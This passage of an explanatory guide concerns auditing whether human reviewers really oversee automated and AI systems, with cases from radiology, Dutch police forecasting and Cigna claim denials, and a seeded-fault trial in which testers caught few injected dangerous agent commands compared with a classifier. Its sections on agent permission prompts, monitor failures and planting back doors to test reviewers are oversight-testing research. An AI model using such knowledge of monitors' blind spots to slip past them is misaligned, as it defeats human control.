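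In the department that looked for lung cancer, radiologists investigated the spots the tool circled by zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring images, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. One radiologist rejected one of three circled areas he had not marked himself and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised that two marks showed normal pieces of bone that can resemble a nodule. Lebovitz and colleagues call such efforts *AI interrogation practices*, meaning ways of relating the tool's output to one's own knowledge.

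In the breast cancer department, radiologists usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. Each radiologist evaluated over 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per case. The third department estimated the maturity of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. Its tool produced answers like "11 years 8 months", which the radiologists could not relate to the textbook. When they disagreed with the tool, they looked at the same X-ray and the same book again and rarely changed their minds.

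Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to question a tool if it reduces their uncertainty, if they have time, and if they have rich material to examine. A chest scan offers many views, whereas a hand X-ray is a single picture. With only three departments, the study cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that professional standing was not enough to make radiologists question a tool. The bone-age algorithm could have produced maps of the areas that influenced its answer, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

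Some argue that people who blindly accept or blindly ignore an AI tool are in a situation much closer to automation than to collaboration. That seems right about acceptance, but a radiologist who ignores the tool has still diagnosed the patient, without any help from it. This radiologist won't be misled by the tool's false marks, but also won't benefit when it correctly marks a tumour they missed. A person who receives two signals, here the images and the AI's opinion of them, may therefore judge one and discard the other, so an auditor should classify what they do with each.

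Without long-term patient outcomes, the study could not show whether the lung radiologists' extra effort made their diagnoses more accurate. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that professionals who routinely change their judgments to match an AI's output may reproduce its errors. Routinely overriding the AI has drawbacks too. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged the area benign. The tool may have been right, but only later follow-up could show whether it was.

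Some doctors have concluded that combining doctors with AI is the problem. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports on an editorial in which Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar call for a clear division of roles between AI systems and radiologists. Rajpurkar says, "We're stuck between distrust and dependence". The lung department is some evidence that a middle way exists, though it takes more time per patient.

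### From messenger to decision-maker

The staff of one Dutch police station went from passing on a computer's forecasts to replacing them, without their managers noticing. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on 31 months of fieldwork, from October 2016 to April 2019, with 565 hours of observation and 33 formal interviews.

The police had developed a Crime Anticipation System that predicted, a week ahead, where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. It used 47 variables, including average house prices and the time since the last burglary, and coloured squares on a map by risk. The station's managers, who allocated officers and equipment, never really looked at the map. They left it to the intelligence officers, low-status back-office staff who until then had mostly searched databases for colleagues.

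At first these officers were messengers. For each weekly overview, they selected a timeframe from a menu 168 times and typed every coloured square they found into a document, because they feared omitting a prediction that might come true. One of them assumed that the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

The officers then tried to understand the predictions. The data scientists who had built the system gave them the list of variables, but couldn't tell them which ones had turned a particular square red. So the officers went to the police records to find out why the system so often predicted burglaries in the morning. Someone who comes home from work to a broken window can report only that the burglary happened between, for example, 08:00 and 18:00, and the officers inferred that the system was using the start of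 that period. They suggested another method, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer objected that the system was predicting break-ins to cars where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

By this stage the officers were both translating and checking. Their checks could not correct the system but could change what the managers saw. The officers cut the weekly predictions from an average of 28 timeframes and 56 locations to five timeframes and two locations, deleted predictions that made no sense to them, and added details such as outdated locks in the neighbourhood.

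Finally they set the forecasts aside. The local IT desk built them a tool for sorting and analysing past crime reports. It made no predictions, but they could follow its calculations. They based their advice on it, sometimes checking the official system afterwards for confirmation. They now presented each recommendation on one slide, with no source. Managers looked at their phones during the presentations and then usually followed the recommendation. The managers still had the authority to decide, but people whose official task was to pass on and explain a map were now making most of the decisions.

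The officers did more than relay the system's forecasts, for two reasons. They had access to records that did not come from the forecasting system, so they could dispute its output on the facts. By sitting down with police officers and managers, they had also learned what the recipients could use. The nurses at Duke had the same kind of knowledge of their recipients.

Some of what the intelligence officers added may have done harm. The system's developers had left out data on individuals to prevent profiling. But after a manager told the officers that predictions would make more sense if they "dared to add suspects", they began to include people who had previously been active in the area, which brought back the kind of data the developers had excluded. The officers also deleted burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before, which discarded the forecasts most likely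 to give the police new information.

The concealment also did harm, because managers who did not know that the officers' advice had replaced the system's could not find out whether it was better or worse. The head of the intelligence department wanted to keep the choice of tools away from the managers, who had asked for clear recommendations. When the station won an award for a 47% fall in burglaries, managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although the officers were already discarding most of its predictions. Waardenburg and colleagues note that burglars may simply have moved on to cybercrime.

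### Sorting the posts at the refund desk

For most roles, an auditor can tell whether a person exercises judgment or only relays information by comparing what they received with what they sent out and observing what they looked at in between.

| What the person does | What an observer would see | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on | The content is unchanged and the person opens nothing else. A message channel could do the same. | The clerk approves after reading the amount and the one-line reason. |
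| Translates | The wording, order or timing changes to suit the receiver, but the claim stays the same. | The clerk rewrites the agent's reason in an email to the customer. |
| Checks | The person compares the signal with another source and holds some cases back for reasons specific to them. | The clerk opens the order history, finds last week's refund and rejects the new one. |
| Decides | Some outcomes differ from anything the signal proposed, and the person can justify them from the facts of the case. | The clerk offers a replacement instead, or halves the refund. |

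It takes more than one case to tell whether a clerk is exercising judgment, and the cases should include awkward ones. A reviewer can ask the clerk to explain a recent approval. A clerk who can only repeat the agent's reason has probably just passed it on. Signs of checking can also mislead, since a clerk may open the order history without reading it.

Suppose the auditor watches for an afternoon and finds that the clerk checks only refunds over $500 and passes on the rest. The clerk never decides, because the software offers only approve and reject. The colleague who receives a resubmitted refund approves it based only on the new reason, which is also passing it on, although both clerks have the same job title. When a customer asks why a refund was smaller than expected, the clerk rewrites the agent's one-line explanation as a friendly paragraph. If the agent got the amount wrong, the clerk's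 reply repeats the error in better prose and under a person's name.

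## Checking whether the person is able to judge

The auditor has found that the refund clerk passes on most refunds without checking them. Before the shop's manager tells the clerk to be more careful, the auditor should ask whether a careful clerk could do any better at this desk. The auditor can imagine the best clerk the shop could hire, working with the same screen, queue and manager, and ask whether that clerk would stop the double refund. If not, the problem is the way the job is set up, and neither warning nor replacing the clerk will fix it.

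### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They argue that a person is effective at this if and only if four conditions hold. The person must have an available action that can avert the harm (*causal power*). They must know enough about the situation to see the risk and choose that action (*epistemic access*). They must be able to decide on the action and carry it out (*self-control*), and they must want to (*fitting intentions*). Hutchins's sailors needed similar knowledge and attention to notice an error, but a person who notices a risk may still be unable or unwilling to avert it.

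A person lacks causal power if their stop button is broken or if the organisation ignores their objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", and the clerk's reject button is one as long as rejected refunds keep coming back. An unattractive option is still real, so a worker whose stop button would halt an entire production line has causal power even if they are reluctant to press it. How much power is enough depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that recommends university applicants it may be enough that a person can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

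Losing the power to choose may also affect how people see their own role. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. These feelings don't measure how well anyone oversaw the drone.

Epistemic access fails when a person has only seconds to respond to a warning, or doesn't know enough about a disease to recognise a wrong diagnosis. It can also fail when a person has plenty of information. For example, a judge who sees a high score for a defendant's risk of reoffending may then notice mainly the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight.

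Sterz and colleagues illustrate a lack of self-control with a person who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. A person can act quickly and still have self-control, so they count a worker who presses the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures someone, as having made a real decision.

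Someone can meet the other conditions and still have the wrong intentions. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software could overrule it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. More ordinary conflicts of interest matter too. A recruiter may have to invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair software. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite applicants who look weaker on paper, the recruiter has to neglect one of these duties.

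Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A clerk who could not have stopped the double refund is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if the clerk's name is on the approval. They caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ.

The paper deliberately leaves open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because this varies from one setting to another. Its argument is conceptual, and it does not test whether posts that meet the conditions catch more errors. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, but a strong condition generally can't make up for a weak one, because all four are needed together. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66% (0.9⁴). If one never held, that figure would be zero.

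Buyers of AI agents are likely to find agents with buttons for intervening more easily than agents that help a person understand what they are doing. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, use a slightly different list: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They report that the builders of the agents they studied emphasise intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. They point out that a pause button is little help to someone who can't tell when to press it.

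### How much a person can read

Time is the easiest limit to check, because it needs only arithmetic. The refund clerk has 54 seconds per case. At an assumed 240 words a minute, the clerk could read 216 words in that time, with none left to open the order history, think or click. If the proposal and the history total 500 words, the clerk can't read both in full for every case.

AI agents' logs are often far longer. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave a team of five agents a trivia question: which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east? One agent planned the work, and the others browsed the web, read files, and wrote and ran code. They exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A question about a baseball player's 1977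 season took 71 messages and 6,368 words, or nearly 27 minutes of reading.

Both answers were wrong. Epperson and colleagues chose these questions because their agents consistently failed them. Newer agents might well get both right, but a reviewer checking this from the log would still have to read it. A person could finish reading 11 logs of 7,230 words in the refund clerk's six-hour day, and reading 400 would take about 200 hours.

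A reviewer can sometimes check an answer without reading the log. Anyone with a list of presidential birthplaces and a map could establish that the correct cities are Braintree and Honolulu. The auditor should therefore time the quickest check that would expose the fault, which may take much less time than reading the whole log. Such a check works only when an outside source can settle the answer. It does not help when the reviewer must also know whether the method was sound, as Passi and Singh found in a biology laboratory.

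An average of 54 seconds also doesn't mean that the clerk must spend 54 seconds on each refund. Suppose a glance takes 10 seconds and a proper check takes three minutes. If the clerk properly checks a share *f* of the cases and glances at the rest, the average time is

180*f* + 10(1 − *f*) = 54

which gives *f* = 44/170, or about 26%. The clerk can properly check 103 refunds a day if the other 297 get only a glance. If the clerk picks the 103 at random, a double refund has about a one-in-four chance of a proper check. Picking the largest refunds does nothing to catch a small double refund. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select which outputs a person reviews, which would give the person more time for each. That helps only if the software can pick out the bad cases. With 4,000 refunds a day, the question of selection hardly arises, since a 10-second glance at each would take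 over 11 hours.

Some roles allow so little time that the person loses the power to intervene as well as the knowledge to judge. Sterz and colleagues note that if an override button is available for only a split second, the person may fail to press it even if they know they should.

### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

A March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum describes an extreme case. The American health insurer Cigna had listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim paired a diagnosis with a test that was not listed for it, a computer flagged the claim and a company doctor signed the denial. Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It is over a decade old and much simpler than today's AI agents, but the doctor's position resembles the refund clerk's.

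According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work across all the doctors. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors signed denials in batches and did not see patient records. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

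The 1.2 seconds is an average, and some claims may have had a closer look. Even without that figure, the reported workload suggests that doctors had little time to judge each claim. An internal spreadsheet listed 121,000 denials by one doctor in January and February 2022. A doctor working 40 hours a week on nothing else would have had about ten seconds for each. At a minute each, the same claims would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

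More time would not have been enough if the doctors saw only codes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Haste doesn't explain everything here, since the second doctor evidently considered the records and still upheld the denial.

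Cigna rejects this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", that the system speeds up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company also said that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides state their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

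Even if Cigna's description is accurate, its doctors could judge only what the review includes. A doctor who has the codes and the policy can notice that the computer has misapplied the policy, but not that a patient's history justifies an exception if the history is left out. Cigna would reply that this is what appeals are for, and it says that its doctors can and would overturn a denial when a patient shows that the test was necessary. In that case, the doctor who signs the initial decision is checking the paperwork, and any judgment about the patient has to wait for an appeal.

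The courts have not decided who is right. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. Courthouse News reported that he dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the patients had not identified the terms in their insurance plans that entitled them to payment. He let some of them pursue claims for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in members' interests. He found that an interpretation of the plan under which "a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He was deciding only whether the patients' allegations, if true, were enough for the case to proceed.

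The parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August 2026. By then, two named plaintiffs remained, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut. The parties proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action on behalf of many other patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

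### Losing skill and attention

A person who is able to judge when they start a job may lose that ability by doing the job. In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called such problems "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared when help is most needed. Skills fade over months or years without practice, but an operator who has not followed what the system was doing can lose awareness within a single shift.

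Bainbridge's paper is an argument, not an experiment, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how quickly skill fades. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* illustrates the danger with the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot suddenly stopped working at high altitude, and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them put the aircraft into a stall and misread the instruments. Hallsworth attributes this to skills they had not used for years. One accident isn't enough to separate the effect of lost practice from that of surprise, but the pilots had the authority and the controls to save the aircraft.

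*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of loss in a hospital system with five sites in North America. The study followed the system through its first year of routine use of an AI tool that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Such a plan must deliver enough radiation to destroy the tumour while sparing healthy tissue. Clinicians could review and adjust each draft. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 specialists who draw up the plans and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

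With the tool, planning was 15% faster, the measured quality of the plans improved and clinicians reported more confidence. But after a few months, some of them began to worry. One said, "My intuition is rusting", and another admitted to accepting suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of expert judgment "intuition rust", and describe its early stages as asymptomatic because they don't show up in standard performance figures.

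The study's methods were qualitative, so it is better evidence that clinicians noticed a decline than of how large the decline was. It covered one tool in one hospital system. During the year, the researchers also responded to clinicians' concerns by adding a display of who had made earlier treatment decisions and why, which changed what they were studying.

Testing people without the tool would give more direct evidence. Ehsan and colleagues cite research that found endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, became worse at doing their work without AI. An auditor could do the same at the refund desk by comparing how clerks handle refunds without the agent's proposal before they start using it and again a year later, since faster approvals and happier clerks would not show whether the clerks can still judge refunds themselves.

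Some people never acquire the skill to judge an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users who learn a task with an agent may not develop the knowledge needed to take over from it. Experts can also lack this knowledge just outside their field, for example when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

Attention can fail because of too much work or too little. Hallsworth describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who used AI, in which a high degree of oversight was linked to 12% more mental fatigue. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may also have more AI to oversee. At the other extreme, a person who signs off on almost everything may become passive, or begin to reject the AI's work out of boredom or resentment. Hallsworth points out that both problems can affect the same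 person on the same day, and that they need almost opposite remedies. Giving the refund clerk fewer cases would relieve the time pressure, but the clerk might then spend the day watching correct refunds go by. An auditor has to measure how quickly attention fades within a session.

### What it costs to say no

A reviewer who has the power, knowledge and attention to stop a bad case may still have good reasons to let it through. An auditor can find many of these reasons by comparing what happens after an approval with what happens after a rejection.

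Rejecting a system's recommendation often takes more paperwork than approving it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overruling a system may hold back if they think they can't explain their reasons well. The same duty to explain could make others more careful, so the effect depends on the design. A form that asks for reasons only after a rejection makes approval easier. If a rejection at the refund desk takes three minutes to write up, the write-up takes longer than three average cases.

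How an organisation measures its reviewers also matters. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. A doctor who stopped to open a patient's file would have looked slow. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished slow doctors, but a doctor scored only on speed gets no credit for preventing a wrong denial.

Cigna also had money at stake. Former executives said that having a nurse and then a doctor process a denial, as was traditional, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay claims for inexpensive tests. With quick signatures, denying those claims could save money. In 2014, Cigna's staff estimated that adding a test of the nervous system to the list would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged that patients would have a worse experience,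 but Cigna added the test. A thorough review of each claim could have wiped out the saving. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that the company had a right to deny, and said that everyone gains when health care costs fall. Cigna may have had the right to deny many of the claims, but that does not give a doctor more reason to look for the ones it denied wrongly.

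Doctors also seldom heard about mistakes in the denials they signed. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If that is right, about 95% of denials would never be looked at again, and a doctor could repeat a mistake without learning of it. Mitchell and colleagues raise a worse possibility for AI agents. Developers commonly train their models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that the reviewer should have stopped.

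Better AI can make good oversight more expensive. Hallsworth cites a paper which suggests that the cost of paying someone to supervise an AI system rises as the system becomes more accurate. A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer effort worth *c*, a share *p* of the cases are bad, and the employer pays a bonus *b* for each bad case the reviewer stops. Careful checking is worth the reviewer's effort only if

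*p* × *b* > *c*

If the effort of a check is worth $1 to a reviewer and one case in 100 is bad, the bonus for catching a bad case must be more than $100 to make checking worthwhile. If one in 10,000 is bad, it must be more than $10,000. Reviewers may check without a bonus, out of professional pride or fear of blame, but the employer can't count on such rare bad cases to keep reviewers interested.

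Good job design can help with motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from doing the job badly, but argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Passi and Singh put more of the burden on employers, who they say should assign oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise it needs. They want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, inspect its records or contest its output, and to treat this work as part of the job instead of an extra duty.

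### A checklist for the post

The auditor should fill in the checklist for one kind of fault at a time. The checklist splits epistemic access into information, time and skill because a lack of each needs a different remedy. If any row fails, the post counts as a relay for that fault. The word "relay" fits a hostile reviewer less well, since a racist admissions officer, for example, changes many outcomes. But the unfair decisions that the officer should have stopped still go through.

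| Condition | What to ask | The post fails if | The refund desk and the double refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Does a "no" stop the case? | The case comes back until someone says yes | Fails, because the agent resubmits the refund to a colleague |
| Information | Can the person see evidence of the fault? | They see only the system's own account | Fails unless the linked order history lists past refunds |
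| Time | How long does the quickest adequate check take? | The checks would take longer than the working day | Fails for about three refunds in four if a check takes three minutes |
| Skill | Could the person handle the case without the system? | They never learned how, or have lost the ability | Doubtful for a clerk who has never processed a refund by hand |
| Attention | Could a normal person stay alert for the whole shift? | The work is too exhausting or too dull | Doubtful, with 400 similar screens and few bad cases |
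| Motive | What happens to a person who says no? | Saying no costs them more than letting a bad case through | Fails if the shop ranks clerks by speed alone |

The shop can also use the results to decide what to fix first. With three minutes per refund and a complete order history, the clerk could find the earlier payment, but the second refund could still go out until the shop stopped resubmissions. Once the shop has fixed that and the other failures, the clerk will be able to judge refunds, but may still click approve without looking.

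## Measuring whether the person does judge

Once the refund clerk is able to judge refunds, the shop can use its records to check whether the clerk does, but the figures that are easiest to collect provide little evidence.

### Why approval rates mislead

If 1% of proposed refunds are bad, a clerk who reviews 400 a day and makes no mistakes rejects four and approves 99%. A clerk who rejects four a day at random also approves 99%, but stops a bad refund only about once every 25 days.

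An approval rate can't show how well a person judges unless you also know what share of cases are bad, and that share is usually unknown. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. If 3% of the commands were bad and users rejected exactly those, their judgment would be perfect. If only 1% were bad, they would be rejecting too many. Accuracy can also mislead when bad cases are rare. If 1% of refund requests are bad, a clerk who approves every request is right 99% of the time but never stops a bad one.

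Asking reviewers how well they checked doesn't solve the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

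Visible activity doesn't show that a person is exercising judgment either. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but often it could not have exposed the defect. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

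Time spent was a better clue. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. But some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, and a clerk who knows the shop measures time can wait before clicking.

### Seeded faults

Dissanayake and colleagues could count the misses because they had planted the defects. A *seeded fault* is a known bad case placed among real ones to test whether the reviewer catches it. A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of bad cases the reviewer stops.

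Airports have long tested baggage screeners with fake threats. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the fake removed. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would otherwise get no practice at finding them, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see.

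*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To find out whether the scores reflected real ability, the researchers compared them with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the fakes also caught more of the real items. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study had found this link in one data set but not in another, so the larger sample is valuable.

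The screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fakes. Some fakes are too easy to spot. At one international airport, screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. A score on seeded faults is therefore better for comparing reviewers, or tracking one reviewer over time, than for predicting how many real faults they will catch.

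Testing also achieves little if nobody uses the results. In *Aviation Security* (2016), the US government's audit office, GAO, called on the agency that runs airport screening to ensure its testing data were complete and to use them fully to improve training.

The method has begun to spread to people who review AI systems. In its guidance *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests "mystery shopping", in which organisations deliberately give reviewers misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws in the work of their own agents, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and measure what share gets past both the automated monitors and the staff behind them. The paper notes that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples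 whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Outside testers have planted flaws to test some AI companies' monitors, but according to the paper, nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who review what those monitors flag.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a large seeded-fault trial of people who approve an agent's actions one at a time. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran even if the tester approved it.

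The testers blocked the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated classifier that replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same however long the session. Fatigue or habit may well explain the difference between testers, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been faster clickers from the start.

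Because each tester had only one fault to notice, the trial also measured only the group's detection rate, not each member's. Perhaps every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or perhaps one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none. The trial can't distinguish these cases, although an employer would change the task in the first case and find out who the careful readers were in the second.

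The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command would not have destroyed any of their own work. This may have made them careless. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers detect in real life. It isn't clear which effect was stronger here.

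Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. It had built the classifier to block destructive commands, so a trial that used clearly dangerous ones favored it. Its account of the trial also omits the classifier's error rate on safe commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. For these reasons, 13.6% is not a good estimate of what programmers catch when they work on their own code. But the gap between people and the classifier was 75 percentage points, and only a very large distortion could explain all of it.

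### What the people added to the classifier

A firm that already has an automated check needs to know a person's *marginal contribution*, which is the number of faults the person would stop that the rest of the system would let through. This number can be much smaller than you would expect from the catch rate.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Since the testers blocked 143 in all, the classifier must have blocked 137 of the same commands, which leaves 110 that both allowed.

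| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 of 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. Adding a person would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, but they would have added only six commands to those the classifier stopped, about 0.6% of all commands.

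Much of this difference arises because the classifier had already caught most of the commands. But the testers also did unusually badly on the ones it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of its 116 misses, or about 16. They caught six (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked. The commands the classifier missed seem to have looked harmless to the testers too.

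If each of the 116 misses involved a different command, a shortfall this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If the misses came from two or three commands repeated across many testers, the shortfall may reflect those commands more than it reflects people and classifiers in general.

The combined figure is also a calculation, because no tester reviewed prompts that the classifier had already screened. A person doing so would see far fewer prompts, which might keep them alert, but would also know that software had checked each one, which might make them less alert. Measuring the combined figure directly would require a trial of the person and the classifier together.

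How much safety a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 10% do. The person who adds the most is therefore the one who catches the most faults that the software misses, and that may not be the person with the highest overall catch rate.

### Sensitivity and suspicion

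A clerk can catch every bad refund by rejecting everything, so a catch rate needs to be read alongside the *false-alarm rate*, the share of good cases that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects 50% of bad refunds and 50% of good ones does no better than chance.

*Signal detection theory* combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. They separate *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from *response bias*, the person's tendency to report an error at a given level of apparent evidence. They argue that the theory covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because otherwise nobody can tell which of the reviewer's rejections were correct.

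In the theory, each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Good cases vary around one average and bad cases around a higher one, and the two ranges overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold, called the *criterion*, and rejects whatever looks more suspicious than that. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the simplest version of the model, in which both ranges are bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is then the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

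d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The testers' catch rate of 13.6% gives a z of −1.10. The trial did not measure their false alarms, but Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If nearly all those prompts are safe, 3% is a rough false-alarm rate, which gives a z of −1.88. Sensitivity is the difference between the two z values, about 0.8.

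The two rates come from different groups of people, one in a staged study and the other at work, and some of the commands in the 3% surely deserved rejection. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, sensitivity would be about 1.2, and with 5% it would be about 0.5. All of these values are low. At 0.8, a reviewer who saw one safe and one dangerous command side by side would pick out the dangerous one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

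Separating sensitivity from the criterion is useful because the two call for different remedies. Suppose the refund clerk has a sensitivity of 0.78 and the manager demands that the clerk catch half of the bad refunds. The clerk can do this by becoming more suspicious, but will then also reject about 22% of the good refunds. On a day with 396 good refunds and four bad ones, the clerk would turn away about 86 honest customers to stop two bad payments. To catch more bad refunds without rejecting so many good ones, the clerk has to get better at telling them apart. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring is worse when the relevant clues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems, so displaying last week's refund beside the new one might help more than a warning to be strict.

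A single score can hide whether an overseer's ability to tell cases apart has changed or only how much evidence they require. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, notes that an overseer's accuracy can change because it tells cases apart better or because it has become more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two AI tools can leave their users equally accurate while changing how much evidence those users demand, and finds that expertise does not protect against this.

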